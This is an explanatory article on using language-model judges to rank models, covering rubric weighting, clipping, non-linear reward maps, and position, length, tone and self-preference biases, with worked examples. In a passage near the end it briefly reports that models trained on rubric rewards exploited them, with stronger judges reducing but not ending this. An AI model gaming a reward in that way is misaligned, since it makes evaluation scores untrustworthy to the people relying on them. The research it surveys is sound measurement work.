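# Judge-based rewards for comparing language models, and how proxy features from judge metadata bias the ranking

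## What a judge-based reward measures and when it misranks models

LLM-as-a-judge evaluation compares language models by having another language model, the judge, grade their outputs. An evaluator picks a set of prompts, collects an answer to each from every model under comparison (the candidate models), asks the judge for a score or verdict on each answer, and ranks the models by their averages, highest first. When each output receives a single number, that number is the judged reward. It corresponds to the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system adjusts its behaviour to get more of some numerical signal. Target quality is what the evaluator wants to know, such as how expert readers would judge the same output. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal in language-model training "at best a proxy objective", and the description fits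 a judge's score in an evaluation equally well.

Summarisation shows why judges became popular. For years researchers scored machine summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and short word sequences that a summary shares with reference summaries of the same article, so a good summary in different words scores badly. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared such metrics with expert ratings. On coherence, the model ranking from ROUGE-L, a common variant, was almost unrelated to the experts' ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.07 (1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones). Other variants did better on factual consistency (0.71 for ROUGE-3), but the references were mediocre. Experts gave them 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, less than they gave many of the machine summaries. A judge can work without references, apply whatever criteria the evaluator writes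 down, and explain its score. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method, lists these advantages together with low cost. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) estimated that judging 1,600 summaries cost about 3.2 US dollars and guessed that human evaluation would cost 10 to 20 times as much. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential account, already described judges that favoured long answers and answers they had written themselves.

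The expert ratings that correlated poorly with ROUGE come from a dataset, also called SummEval, that researchers now use to test judges. Fabbri and colleagues took 100 news articles and one summary of each article from each of 16 models. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences build into a whole), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether each sentence is well written) and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content). Agreement among the experts was poor at first, at 0.41, and rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they rechecked outlying scores. They could see one another's scores while doing so, which probably accounts for some of the rise. The crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. So even on a dataset with careful instructions,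 a definition of target quality as "what humans think of the summary" has to specify which humans.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

A pointwise judge sees one output and scores it. For example, the prompt in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* contains definitions of the four SummEval criteria, the article and one summary. A pairwise judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie. The evaluator then computes each model's win rate or fits a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each candidate model a strength so that the differences in strength best fit the pairwise results. A listwise judge ranks a whole set of outputs.

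*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human reference summaries with summaries from five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Judges scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria and also ranked all six summaries of each source. The researchers then converted the rankings into pairwise win rates. The human summaries won 70 to 95 per cent of these comparisons, but several models matched or slightly beat them on coherence and conciseness. An overall verdict therefore depends on how much each criterion counts, whether or not anyone specified the weights.

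The three forms are not interchangeable, although in principle one can sort pointwise scores or chain pairwise verdicts into a list. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give output A a 5 and output B a 4, then fail to choose A when comparing the two side by side. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The arithmetic below uses pointwise scores because they average directly into a value for each model.

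### Three questions a score may answer

People use the same score to answer three different questions. The first is how good a single output is, such as whether a newspaper could print a summary. The second is which of several outputs for one prompt is best, as when a system drafts four summaries and shows the user only one. The third is which model is best on average over a set of prompts, which is what a ranking of models is meant to show.

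A judge that does well on one of these may still do poorly on the others. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes judges whose scores agree well with quality over a whole dataset but only weakly separate the outputs for any one prompt. Suppose that summaries of a short match report are nearly all good and summaries of a tangled court ruling are nearly all poor. A judge whose scores reflect only the difference between the articles will agree with readers overall, but it can't help choose among four summaries of the ruling. It also can't help rank models that all summarise the same articles, because each article adds the same amount to every model's total.

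Errors in single verdicts, however, can average out. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. None of the judges agreed much with the users on individual comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. But two of the judges (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) ranked the nine models in nearly the same order as the users, with a tau of 0.89. Two others reached 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna only 0.17. The low kappas make the judges look worse than they are, because each verdict is checked against one user's vote, which may be unusual. Unusual votes average out over the hundred or so votes per pair of models, but errors that consistently go in the same direction do not.

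### When biases cancel and when they reverse the order

There is an exact way to say this. Let V(k) be the value of model k, meaning its average target quality over the prompts, and let J(k) be its average judge score. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, start from an identity (their candidates are customer-service set-ups, but the algebra does not care):

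V(k) = mean judge score of k + mean of (quality − judge score) for k

The last term is what one must add to the judge's average to get the truth. With its sign turned round it is the model-specific bias, b(k), the average amount by which the judge overrates model k. So V(k) = J(k) − b(k), and for two models A and B

V(A) − V(B) = [J(A) − J(B)] − [b(A) − b(B)]

If the judge overrates both by the same amount, the second bracket is zero and the judged gap equals the true gap. A judge could add 0.3 to everything it scores and still rank perfectly. Now suppose that A is the better model. The judge puts B first when J(B) > J(A), and by the equation this happens exactly when

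b(B) − b(A) > V(A) − V(B)

that is, when the judge favours the worse model by more than the quality gap between the two. If it favours B by less than the gap, A's lead shrinks but A stays ahead. If it favours A, the lead grows, which misstates the size of the difference and leaves the order alone. For pairwise verdicts the same reasoning applies to win rates: the judge's win rate for A over B is the human win rate plus a bias for that pair, and the order flips when the bias carries it across one half.

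The size of bias needed to misrank two models therefore depends on how close their true scores are. On relevance, the SummEval experts gave summaries by BART an average of 4.25 on a five-point scale, and gave 4.26 and 4.27 to two versions of Pegasus, another summarisation model of that period. A difference in bias of 0.03 points is enough to change the order of these three, but lifting the weakest model in the set, at 3.15, above BART would take a difference of more than a full point.

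Reversals also occur in experiments. In document search, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared search systems built on language models with reference "oracle" systems. The judges ranked every language-model system above the oracles, reversing the order. Liu and colleagues excluded each model's judgements of its own summaries from their averages. When they included these judgements, the order of human and model flipped for some models on some criteria.

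Treating all models alike makes a judge safe only in a narrow sense of "alike". Suppose a judge passes 80 per cent of good summaries and 30 per cent of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. A model with 80 per cent good summaries gets a pass rate of 0.70, and a model with 60 per cent gets 0.60. The judge ranks them correctly, although its equal error rates produce different biases for the two models (−0.10 and 0). Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that the order is always correct when there are two score levels, the judge's error rates are equal for all candidates, and the judge does better than chance.

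The guarantee does not hold with three levels. Suppose the judge gives bad summaries (true score 1) an average of 1.2, decent ones (2) an average of 2.6 and excellent ones (3) an average of 2.8, barely separating decent from excellent. Model A writes 45 per cent bad and 55 per cent excellent summaries, for a true mean of 2.10. Model B writes only decent ones, for a true mean of 2.00. The judge's means are 2.08 for A and 2.60 for B, so the worse model wins. Someone who knew the judge's error rates could correct the ranking, but those rates can't be learned from judge scores alone. Vossler and colleagues show that with three or more levels, no number of such scores can determine the order of some candidates. The judge's bias cancels only if its average is the same for every model, and that average can differ when models produce different mixes of outputs, even if the judge treats equal outputs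 equally.

### Why more prompts do not help

In an invented example, model A has true quality 0.74 and a mean judge score of 0.76, while model B has true quality 0.70 and a mean judge score of 0.80. The judge's scores are therefore too high by 0.02 for A and 0.10 for B. This 0.08 difference in bias is twice the quality gap of 0.04, so B ranks ahead by 0.04 even though A is better. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across outputs and the two sets of scores are independent, then with n prompts each mean has a standard error of 0.2/√n, and the difference between the means has a standard error of 0.2√(2/n).

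| Prompts | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval around B's judged lead of 0.04 | Chance that B comes out ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.028 | −0.015 to 0.095 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.022 to 0.058 | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.034 to 0.046 | practically 100% |

B's true lead over A is −0.04, so A is the better model. With 100 prompts, a careful evaluator would report that the difference is not statistically significant, and A would rank first by chance about one time in twelve. With 10,000 prompts, the confidence interval is ten times narrower but still centered on the wrong value. Ao and colleagues warn that where biases differ, further judge scores can "amplify confidence in the wrong choice".

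Noise is the part of the error that changes from one output to the next and shrinks with the square root of the sample size, while bias remains however large the sample. The usual error bars on a leaderboard cover only noise. Vossler and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out bias, using 19 models and two deliberately imperfect judges. They computed 95 per cent intervals for each model's rank by the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the prompts at random and records how much the ranks move. Such intervals should contain the true rank 95 per cent of the time, but they did so only 56 per cent of the time on GPQA and 47 per cent on MMLU Pro, two sets of multiple-choice questions with known answers, and 37 per cent on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The "true" Omni-MATH scores came from a judge that was given the reference solution, so that figure is less certain. On MT-Bench,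 where the models' scores were far apart, the intervals always contained the true rank.

The Arena data also support this. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference and asked how many verdicts a judge needed to reproduce its direction reliably. Haiku and Flash-Lite did so with 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, often fewer than the number of human votes required. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 8 pairs and GPT-6 Luna on 16. Han and Kim attribute this to judge bias. However, some of those pairs may have had judged win rates too close to one half for 100 verdicts to establish a direction. A larger sample would establish one, but it might not match the users' preference.

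Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the kind at hand would determine it. Unlimited judge scores determine J(A) and J(B) but not V(A) and V(B), because means of 0.76 and 0.80 would look the same if the judge had no bias and B really were the better model. Ao and colleagues prove in general that judge scores alone cannot guarantee finding the best candidate. Identifying the order requires either a different kind of data, such as expert ratings of some outputs, or an assumption about the biases.

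Confounding is a separate problem, which occurs when a third factor influences both of the things being compared, so that they move together for reasons other than the one under study. For example, an evaluator might notice that summaries in which the judge flags many doubtful claims also get low expert ratings, and decide to use the flag count as a measure of quality. Long, dense articles may cause both the flags and the low ratings, in which case the count partly measures the article. Similarly, if model A summarised sports pages and model B summarised court rulings, the difference in their scores would reflect the subjects as well as the models. Running both models on the same articles removes this confounder, but it doesn't change b(A) or b(B), because the judge still scores A's prose in one case and B's in the other.

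## How rubric scores are combined into one reward

The equations above treat the judge's score as a single number. When the judge uses a rubric, that number is calculated from the rubric scores, and the evaluator chooses most of the steps in the calculation.

### From a judge prompt to a reward

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) used a plain prompt for the SummEval data. The prompt tells the judge to be a careful evaluator of news summaries, names and defines one criterion, supplies the article and the summary, and requests a single integer from 1 to 5. Scoring one summary on four criteria therefore takes four calls to the judge. A program reads the first valid integer in each reply and queries the judge once more if it finds none.

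Suppose the judge returns 4 for coherence, 5 for consistency, 5 for fluency and 3 for relevance. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 puts these on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.75, 1, 1 and 0.5. If the evaluator gives the criteria weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the reward is 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.80. In general, for an output y to a prompt x,

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

where c_j is the score on criterion j and w_j is its weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Many rubrics use yes-or-no criteria, so that each c_j is 0 or 1 and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the output meets.

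Some rubrics also give negative weights to things an output should not do. The denominator then sums only the positive weights, so a flawless output still scores 1. If the rubric above had a penalty of 0.3 for an invented quotation, and the summary contained one, the summary's reward would drop to 0.50. Enough penalties would make the reward negative, but the usual formula, as given in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), clips it to between 0 and 1.

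Two models can swap ranks depending on whether scores are clipped before or after averaging. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, in which each criterion is worth −10 to +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes clipping the score of every response, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes letting single scores go negative and clipping only their average. If one model scores −0.4 on one conversation and 1.0 on another, and a second model scores 0.4 on both, clipping each response puts the first model ahead, 0.5 to 0.4, because its −0.4 is raised to 0. Clipping only the average puts the first model behind, 0.3 to 0.4, because the negative score for its harmful answer counts in full.

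The last step is to average over prompts. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, computes the weighted share for each task and then takes a plain average of those shares, so a task with thirty criteria counts as much as a task with five. Pooling all the criteria would give tasks with longer rubrics more weight.

### Explicit weights and overall scores

Reinforcement learning had worked well in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer. For questions without a checkable answer, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) proposed using a rubric written for each question as the reward, and tested this in medicine and science. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9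 respectively. Pitfall criteria are worded positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so they don't need negative weights.

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into one reward. Explicit aggregation uses the formula above, with a separate verdict on each criterion. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. Models trained on the single rating did best overall. They note that fixed weighted sums are easier to interpret but "can be brittle". The result comes from training a small model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so it is only indirect evidence about which method ranks finished models better.

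For a ranking, the main difference is who sets the weights. With explicit aggregation, anyone can recompute the rewards under other weights and see which criterion lowered a model's rank. With an overall score, the judge applies its own weights without stating them. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated these weights by fitting judges' overall verdicts to their verdicts on separate attributes. Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness. Replacing one of these judges with the other would change what the evaluation measures, even with the same prompt. One advantage of an overall score is that the judge can react to something the formula can't express, such as a single false sentence that makes an otherwise good summary useless.

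### When the weights decide the winner

Suppose two models summarise the same articles. Model A averages 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.6 for coverage, and model B averages 0.7 and 0.9.

| Weights (faithfulness / coverage) | Reward of A | Reward of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The judge's scores are the same in every row, and neither ranking involves an error by the judge. A newspaper that prints the summaries should probably care more about faithfulness, while a researcher who uses them to decide which articles to open may care more about coverage. Equal weights are also a choice, and here they favour B. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), equal weights let an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beat a correct one because the wrong one has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria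 cause a similar problem because they reward an output several times for the same property.

It isn't clear how often this matters in practice. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed, varied only the weighting and grouping, and found no consistent improvement from either. *FinTrace* (2026) ranked 13 models on financial tasks using nine metrics, six of them judged by a language model. Changing how the metrics were combined, or dropping one at a time, left the top three models in place and gave a Kendall's tau of at least 0.974 with the published ranking. These results are compatible with the example. A model that is ahead on every criterion stays ahead under any positive weights, and models often differ mainly in general ability. Weights can change the order when one model is better on some criteria and worse on others, which is more likely among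 close competitors.

A criterion's effective weight may also differ from the weight the evaluator assigned. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for outputs that meet the criterion minus its average score for outputs that don't. The criterion's influence on the reward is its weight times this gain. Suppose a judge gives faithful summaries 0.9 on average and unfaithful ones 0.7, but gives complete summaries 0.9 and incomplete ones 0.3. The gains are 0.2 and 0.6, so under equal weights completeness counts three times as much as faithfulness.

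Fan and colleagues measured the effect with Mistral-7B as the judge, on data with a known correct verdict for every criterion. When one output in a pair met more criteria than the other, the summed scores ranked the pair correctly 99.00 per cent of the time if the unequal gains favoured the better output, and 86.44 per cent if they favoured the other one. Using the correct verdicts to rescale each criterion so that all gains were equal made the ranking worse. The share of groups of outputs in entirely the right order fell from 75.30 to 70.26 per cent, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

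The extreme case is a criterion that every output satisfies. As Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RARE*, such a criterion adds the same constant to every reward, so it does not affect the ranking. If a rubric gives 70 per cent of the weight to faithfulness and the rest to coverage, but the judge gives every candidate model full marks for faithfulness, the ranking depends only on coverage.

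### When a non-linear map decides the winner

With a weighted sum, a model's average reward equals the weighted sum of its average criterion scores. This stops being true if the evaluator passes each output's total through a curve before averaging. Consider the logistic map

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 0.9)/0.02))

which is close to 0 for scores well below 0.9, close to 1 for scores well above it, and very steep in between. Model C scores 0.80 on half of its summaries and 0.94 on the other half, for a plain average of 0.87. Model D always scores 0.88. D is ahead on the plain average. But g(0.80) is 0.007 and g(0.94) is 0.881, which gives C an average reward of 0.444, while D gets g(0.88) = 0.269. The map never changes which of two single outputs is better, and it still reverses the two models.

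This could be the right answer for an editor who can print only summaries that score above 0.9, because C produces one half the time and D never does. Evaluators apply the same idea with hard thresholds. For example, *AsymmetryZero* (2026) passes a task if the weighted sum of its criteria reaches a threshold, which also makes ties more common. But a steep map would be a strange choice if readers get some benefit from every improvement in a summary. If the share of C's outputs above any given score were always at least as large as D's, no increasing map could put D ahead, so comparing the two distributions shows whether the choice of map can matter.

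Steep maps also amplify judge bias. Suppose the judge overrates D by 0.02, recording 0.90 instead of 0.88. This adds 0.02 to D's average on the plain scale, but the logistic map raises D's reward from 0.269 to 0.500, and D overtakes C. A bias too small to matter in one reward can therefore reverse the order in another. The definition of the reward also affects how well statistical methods recover a model's value, as Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) found in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* with stored outputs from summarisation and coding tasks.

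### Whether judges follow the rubric

These calculations all assume that a score of 4 means what the rubric says it means. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant the worst level, while keeping the criteria unchanged. They then converted each reversed score s back to the original scale as 6 − s. If a judge follows the rubric's wording, its converted score should match its original score.

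Judges don't always give the same scores when a prompt is repeated, so the researchers also ran the normal prompt twice. The difference between agreement on the repeat and agreement after reversal measures the effect of reversal beyond ordinary inconsistency. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks, including the 1,600 SummEval summaries, which the judges scored for coherence, consistency and relevance. The table shows results for four of the judges on SummEval. Its last column compares the rankings of the summarisation models under the normal and reversed scales.

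| Judge | Same score on a repeat | Same score after reversal | Shortfall | Kendall's tau between the two rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.837 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.963 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.820 |

Of the seven judges, GPT-4o-mini had the largest shortfall and Qwen3.5-27B the smallest. For every judge except GPT-5.4, the shortfall was smallest on consistency, perhaps because a judge can check a summary's claims against the article but has to form its own standard for coherence.

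The shortfall on single scores does not reliably predict how much the ranking changes. Gemma changed many scores but kept nearly the same order of models, as expected if reversal moved every model's scores by similar amounts. GPT-5.4 changed few scores beyond its usual inconsistency, yet its two rankings differed more. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, so a tau of 0.82 means that roughly 11 pairs swapped places. Some of those swaps are noise, since the tau figures are not corrected for the judge's inconsistency. Averaging the two directions slightly raised agreement with human ratings of single summaries for six of the seven judges, but Kim and colleagues found no clear change in how well the rankings of models matched the human ones.

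Shifting the scale should matter even less than reversing it. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had judges rate the coherence of SummEval summaries on four five-point scales that differed only in their starting number. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change a rank correlation, so a judge that used all four scales the same way would have the same Spearman correlation with the human ratings in every column below.

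| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

The judges were biased towards particular scores. On the scale from 2 to 6, Llama models mostly gave 4, and the smaller Qwen models tended to give 2. A judge that gives nearly everything a 4 can do little to separate good summaries from bad ones. No single score range was best for both judges, so none can be recommended as a safe default. The largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, and the size of the effect may not carry over to the much stronger judges in use in 2026.

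Scale tests cover one criterion at a time. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its verdicts on the individual criteria, a property they call schematic adherence. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries in which the judge compares each answer with a baseline model's. Judges compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted a regression to predict the overall verdict from the five ratings, first as a weighted sum and then with squares and products of the ratings added, and recorded the share of variance that neither version explained.

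That share was 26.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 51.9 for QwQ-32B with reasoning on. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was between 87.4 and 90.5 with reasoning off and fell to 70.8 with reasoning on.

Some of the unexplained 90 per cent may come from judges following the prompt, which told them to reflect on how much each criterion should count in the domain at hand. If a judge stressed correctness for a proof and style for a wedding speech, one set of weights fitted to all the queries would miss that. The unexplained share also includes random variation and any real merit or flaw that the judge noticed but the five criteria left out. GPT-4o-mini had a much smaller unexplained share under the same instructions, so the instructions alone probably don't account for the DeepSeek result. *JudgeProfile* reports that, among newer judges, attribute verdicts predict overall verdicts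 at 74 to 82 per cent under a six-criterion rubric, but it uses a different measure, so the figures are not directly comparable.

When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into one Elo-style rating per model, the criteria explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the ratings. They conclude that the conversion hides the judges' incoherence. That may be true, but the figure would also rise because averaging over hundreds of queries removes noise from single verdicts, and because five weights fit a short list of models far more easily than they fit thousands of comparisons. The figure doesn't measure whether the ranking is right.

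In the same study, rankings by different criteria were nearly identical, with correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. This could be a halo effect, where a good general impression raises every sub-score, or good answers may tend to be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, warns that raw correlations between criteria alone are no evidence of a halo. Twelve judges had raw correlations between 0.48 and 0.79, but after the researchers allowed for real differences between essays, the average was 0.26, about the same as in one of the human groups. The same ambiguity complicates the earlier finding that rankings often survive a change of weights, because a ranking would be stable whether some models really are better at everything or the judge can't tell the criteria apart.

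### A misapplied rubric and an incomplete one

A judged reward can be wrong because the judge misapplied the rubric or because the rubric left something out. Let F(k) be the average reward that model k would get if the judge applied the rubric without error. The model-specific bias then splits into two parts:

b(k) = [J(k) − F(k)] + [F(k) − V(k)]

The first bracket is the judge's error and the second is the rubric's.

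Judges misapply even explicit criteria. In *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o was right on 67.0 per cent of criteria about form and 61.3 per cent of those about the order of items, though a simple program could often check such criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) collects cases in which judges ignored a stated requirement or added one of their own. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, failed an answer that described the right software filter because it didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard. Judges can also differ in how strictly they apply the same criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash on 2,793 verdicts about three research systems. The judges disagreed on 600, and Gemini was more lenient in 452 of these. Leniency applied equally to every system would not change the ranking, but the disagreement varied by system.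 Cohen's kappa was 0.654 for the weakest system and only 0.398 for the top one.

Even a perfect judge can give the wrong score if the rubric is incomplete. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric covers only the capital, so the answer receives full marks. Rubrics written by language models seem especially prone to such gaps. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best generation method recovered 53.8 per cent of the criteria human experts had written. For an impossible request to "handle all cases", the human rubric rewarded an answer that admitted the limits, while the generated one rewarded an answer that covered implementation details.

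A rubric can also name the right criterion but define it wrongly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examined three papers that had judges score fluency on SummEval. The first used the original definition but confused lack of fluency with disfluency, a speech disorder. The second gave no definition, and the third wrote its own. A judge could follow any of these prompts faithfully and still measure something other than what the SummEval experts rated.

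The two faults need different remedies. A better judge reduces J(k) − F(k) but not F(k) − V(k). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a matching pattern in training, where stronger judges reduced the exploitation of rubrics but did not end it. The scale tests and schematic adherence also test only the judge's behavior, so a judge could pass all of them with a rubric that omits half of what readers want. Even experts who check the judge's verdicts criterion by criterion will miss what is missing from the rubric. To find those omissions, someone has to rate the outputs for overall quality without using the rubric.

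## What judges reward besides quality

A judge with a complete rubric may still respond to things the rubric doesn't mention, such as which answer comes first, how long it is or who wrote it. Researchers usually list these biases by cause, but a bias can change the order of models A and B only through the difference b(A) − b(B), where b is the average amount the bias adds to a model's score. A preference for long answers can create such a difference because some models regularly write longer answers than others, whereas coming first isn't a lasting trait of any model.

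### Position

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing judges the two similar answers in both orders. Most of the judges favoured whichever answer came first. Newer judges do this less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial answer pairs. Swapping the order changed 32.0 per cent of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 11.7 to 14.7 per cent of those of four MiniMax models.

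Randomising the order makes this bias mostly harmless. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content in a share p of comparisons, and otherwise decides on content, choosing model A with probability w. If each model comes first half the time, A's win rate is

p/2 + (1 − p)w = 1/2 + (1 − p)(w − 1/2)

For any p below 1, this is on the same side of one half as w, so position bias shrinks the lead between two models that the judge compares directly but can't reverse their order. With p = 0.3, the lead shrinks by 30 per cent, and the evaluator needs about twice as many comparisons to detect it.

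Benchmarks that compare every model with a common baseline are less safe, because p may differ between models. Suppose A beats the baseline 70 per cent of the time when judged on content, but its answers are so similar to the baseline's that the judge goes by position in half of the comparisons (p = 0.5). B wins 65 per cent on content, with p = 0.1. If the answers are shown in random order, A scores 60 per cent and B scores 63.5, so B ranks first. These numbers are invented, but *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges chose by position more often when two summaries shared more of their wording.

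Some evaluators run every pair in both orders and count inconsistent verdicts as ties. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that swapping positions lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 6.5 and 7.5 points for two other judges. The loss probably comes from inconsistent verdicts turning into ties. If so, it matters much less for a ranking, where a tie gives each model half a win, than for someone who needs the right answer on each pair.

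### Length and tone

Length bias doesn't average out with more samples or when the order of the summaries is swapped. Suppose a judge adds 0.02 to the reward for every extra 50 words, and model B's summaries are 150 words longer than model A's on average. B then gains 0.06 over A and ranks first if A's true lead is smaller than that. The bias cancels if both models write summaries of the same length.

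Estimates of verbosity bias differ widely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and the highest verbosity bias it found was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. It warns against generalising from one pairwise rubric and one way of measuring length. Yang, Hou and Yang added a fixed piece of harmless padding to LLMBar answers, and their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. The two studies use different scales, so their figures can't be compared directly, but a low figure on one benchmark doesn't show that padding has no effect elsewhere.

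Longer answers are sometimes better. To separate this from a preference for length itself, *Judging the Judges* used some pairs where the longer answer added only filler and others where the shorter answer was cut off. All the judges preferred the complete answer to the cut-off one, 88 to 100 per cent of the time. On the padded pairs, three judges favoured the longer answer (by 0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude favoured the shorter one (−0.12). A wordy model could therefore gain from one judge and lose from another. These studies measured verdicts on altered answers and did not test whether length changed a ranking of models.

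Human readers seem to treat length differently from judges. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges and people rated how verbose the same outputs were. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with raw length, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. This suggests that judges rely on word count where people also consider something else, perhaps whether the words were needed. That is not the same as preferring long answers, since a judge may consider verbosity a fault. The paper adds that neither reversing the order nor using several judges removes a bias that all the judges share.

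A confident tone can have a similar effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) rewrote one of two near-equivalent summaries to sound more confident without changing its facts. They used five small open models as judges, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Between 4 and 11 per cent of verdicts moved to the confident version. When they prompted the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, the shift grew to 8 to 14 per cent. They suspect that criteria such as fluency lead judges to give an assertive tone more credit than it deserves.

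### The judge's own family

Many evaluators use a judge from the same company as one of the candidate models. In the *MemoryCD* benchmark (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), models use an Amazon customer's past reviews to write new reviews or review titles as that customer would. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored the texts of all three models, including its own, from 1 to 10, with the customer's real text for comparison.

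| Task and candidate model | GPT-5 as judge | Claude as judge | Gemini as judge | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Titles: GPT-5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.43 |
| Titles: Claude | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.60 |
| Titles: Gemini | 5.7 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 5.80 |
| Reviews: GPT-5 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.13 |
| Reviews: Claude | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.10 |
| Reviews: Gemini | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.53 |

On titles, every judge ranked its own model first. Only one model can be best, so at least two of the judges must have ranked some pair of models in the wrong order, unless the models are equally good or the gaps are noise. Noise is possible, because some gaps are only 0.1 or 0.2 and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. But noise would be unlikely to favour the judge's own model every time.

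One can estimate how much two judges favor their own texts without knowing the true quality. GPT-5 and Claude each scored their own titles 0.5 above the other's. GPT-5's lead over Claude is therefore 0.5 with GPT-5 as judge and −0.5 with Claude as judge, a difference of 1.0. This difference is the sum of the two judges' preferences for their own texts, because the subtraction cancels the true quality gap and any general strictness of either judge. Statisticians call this calculation difference-in-differences.

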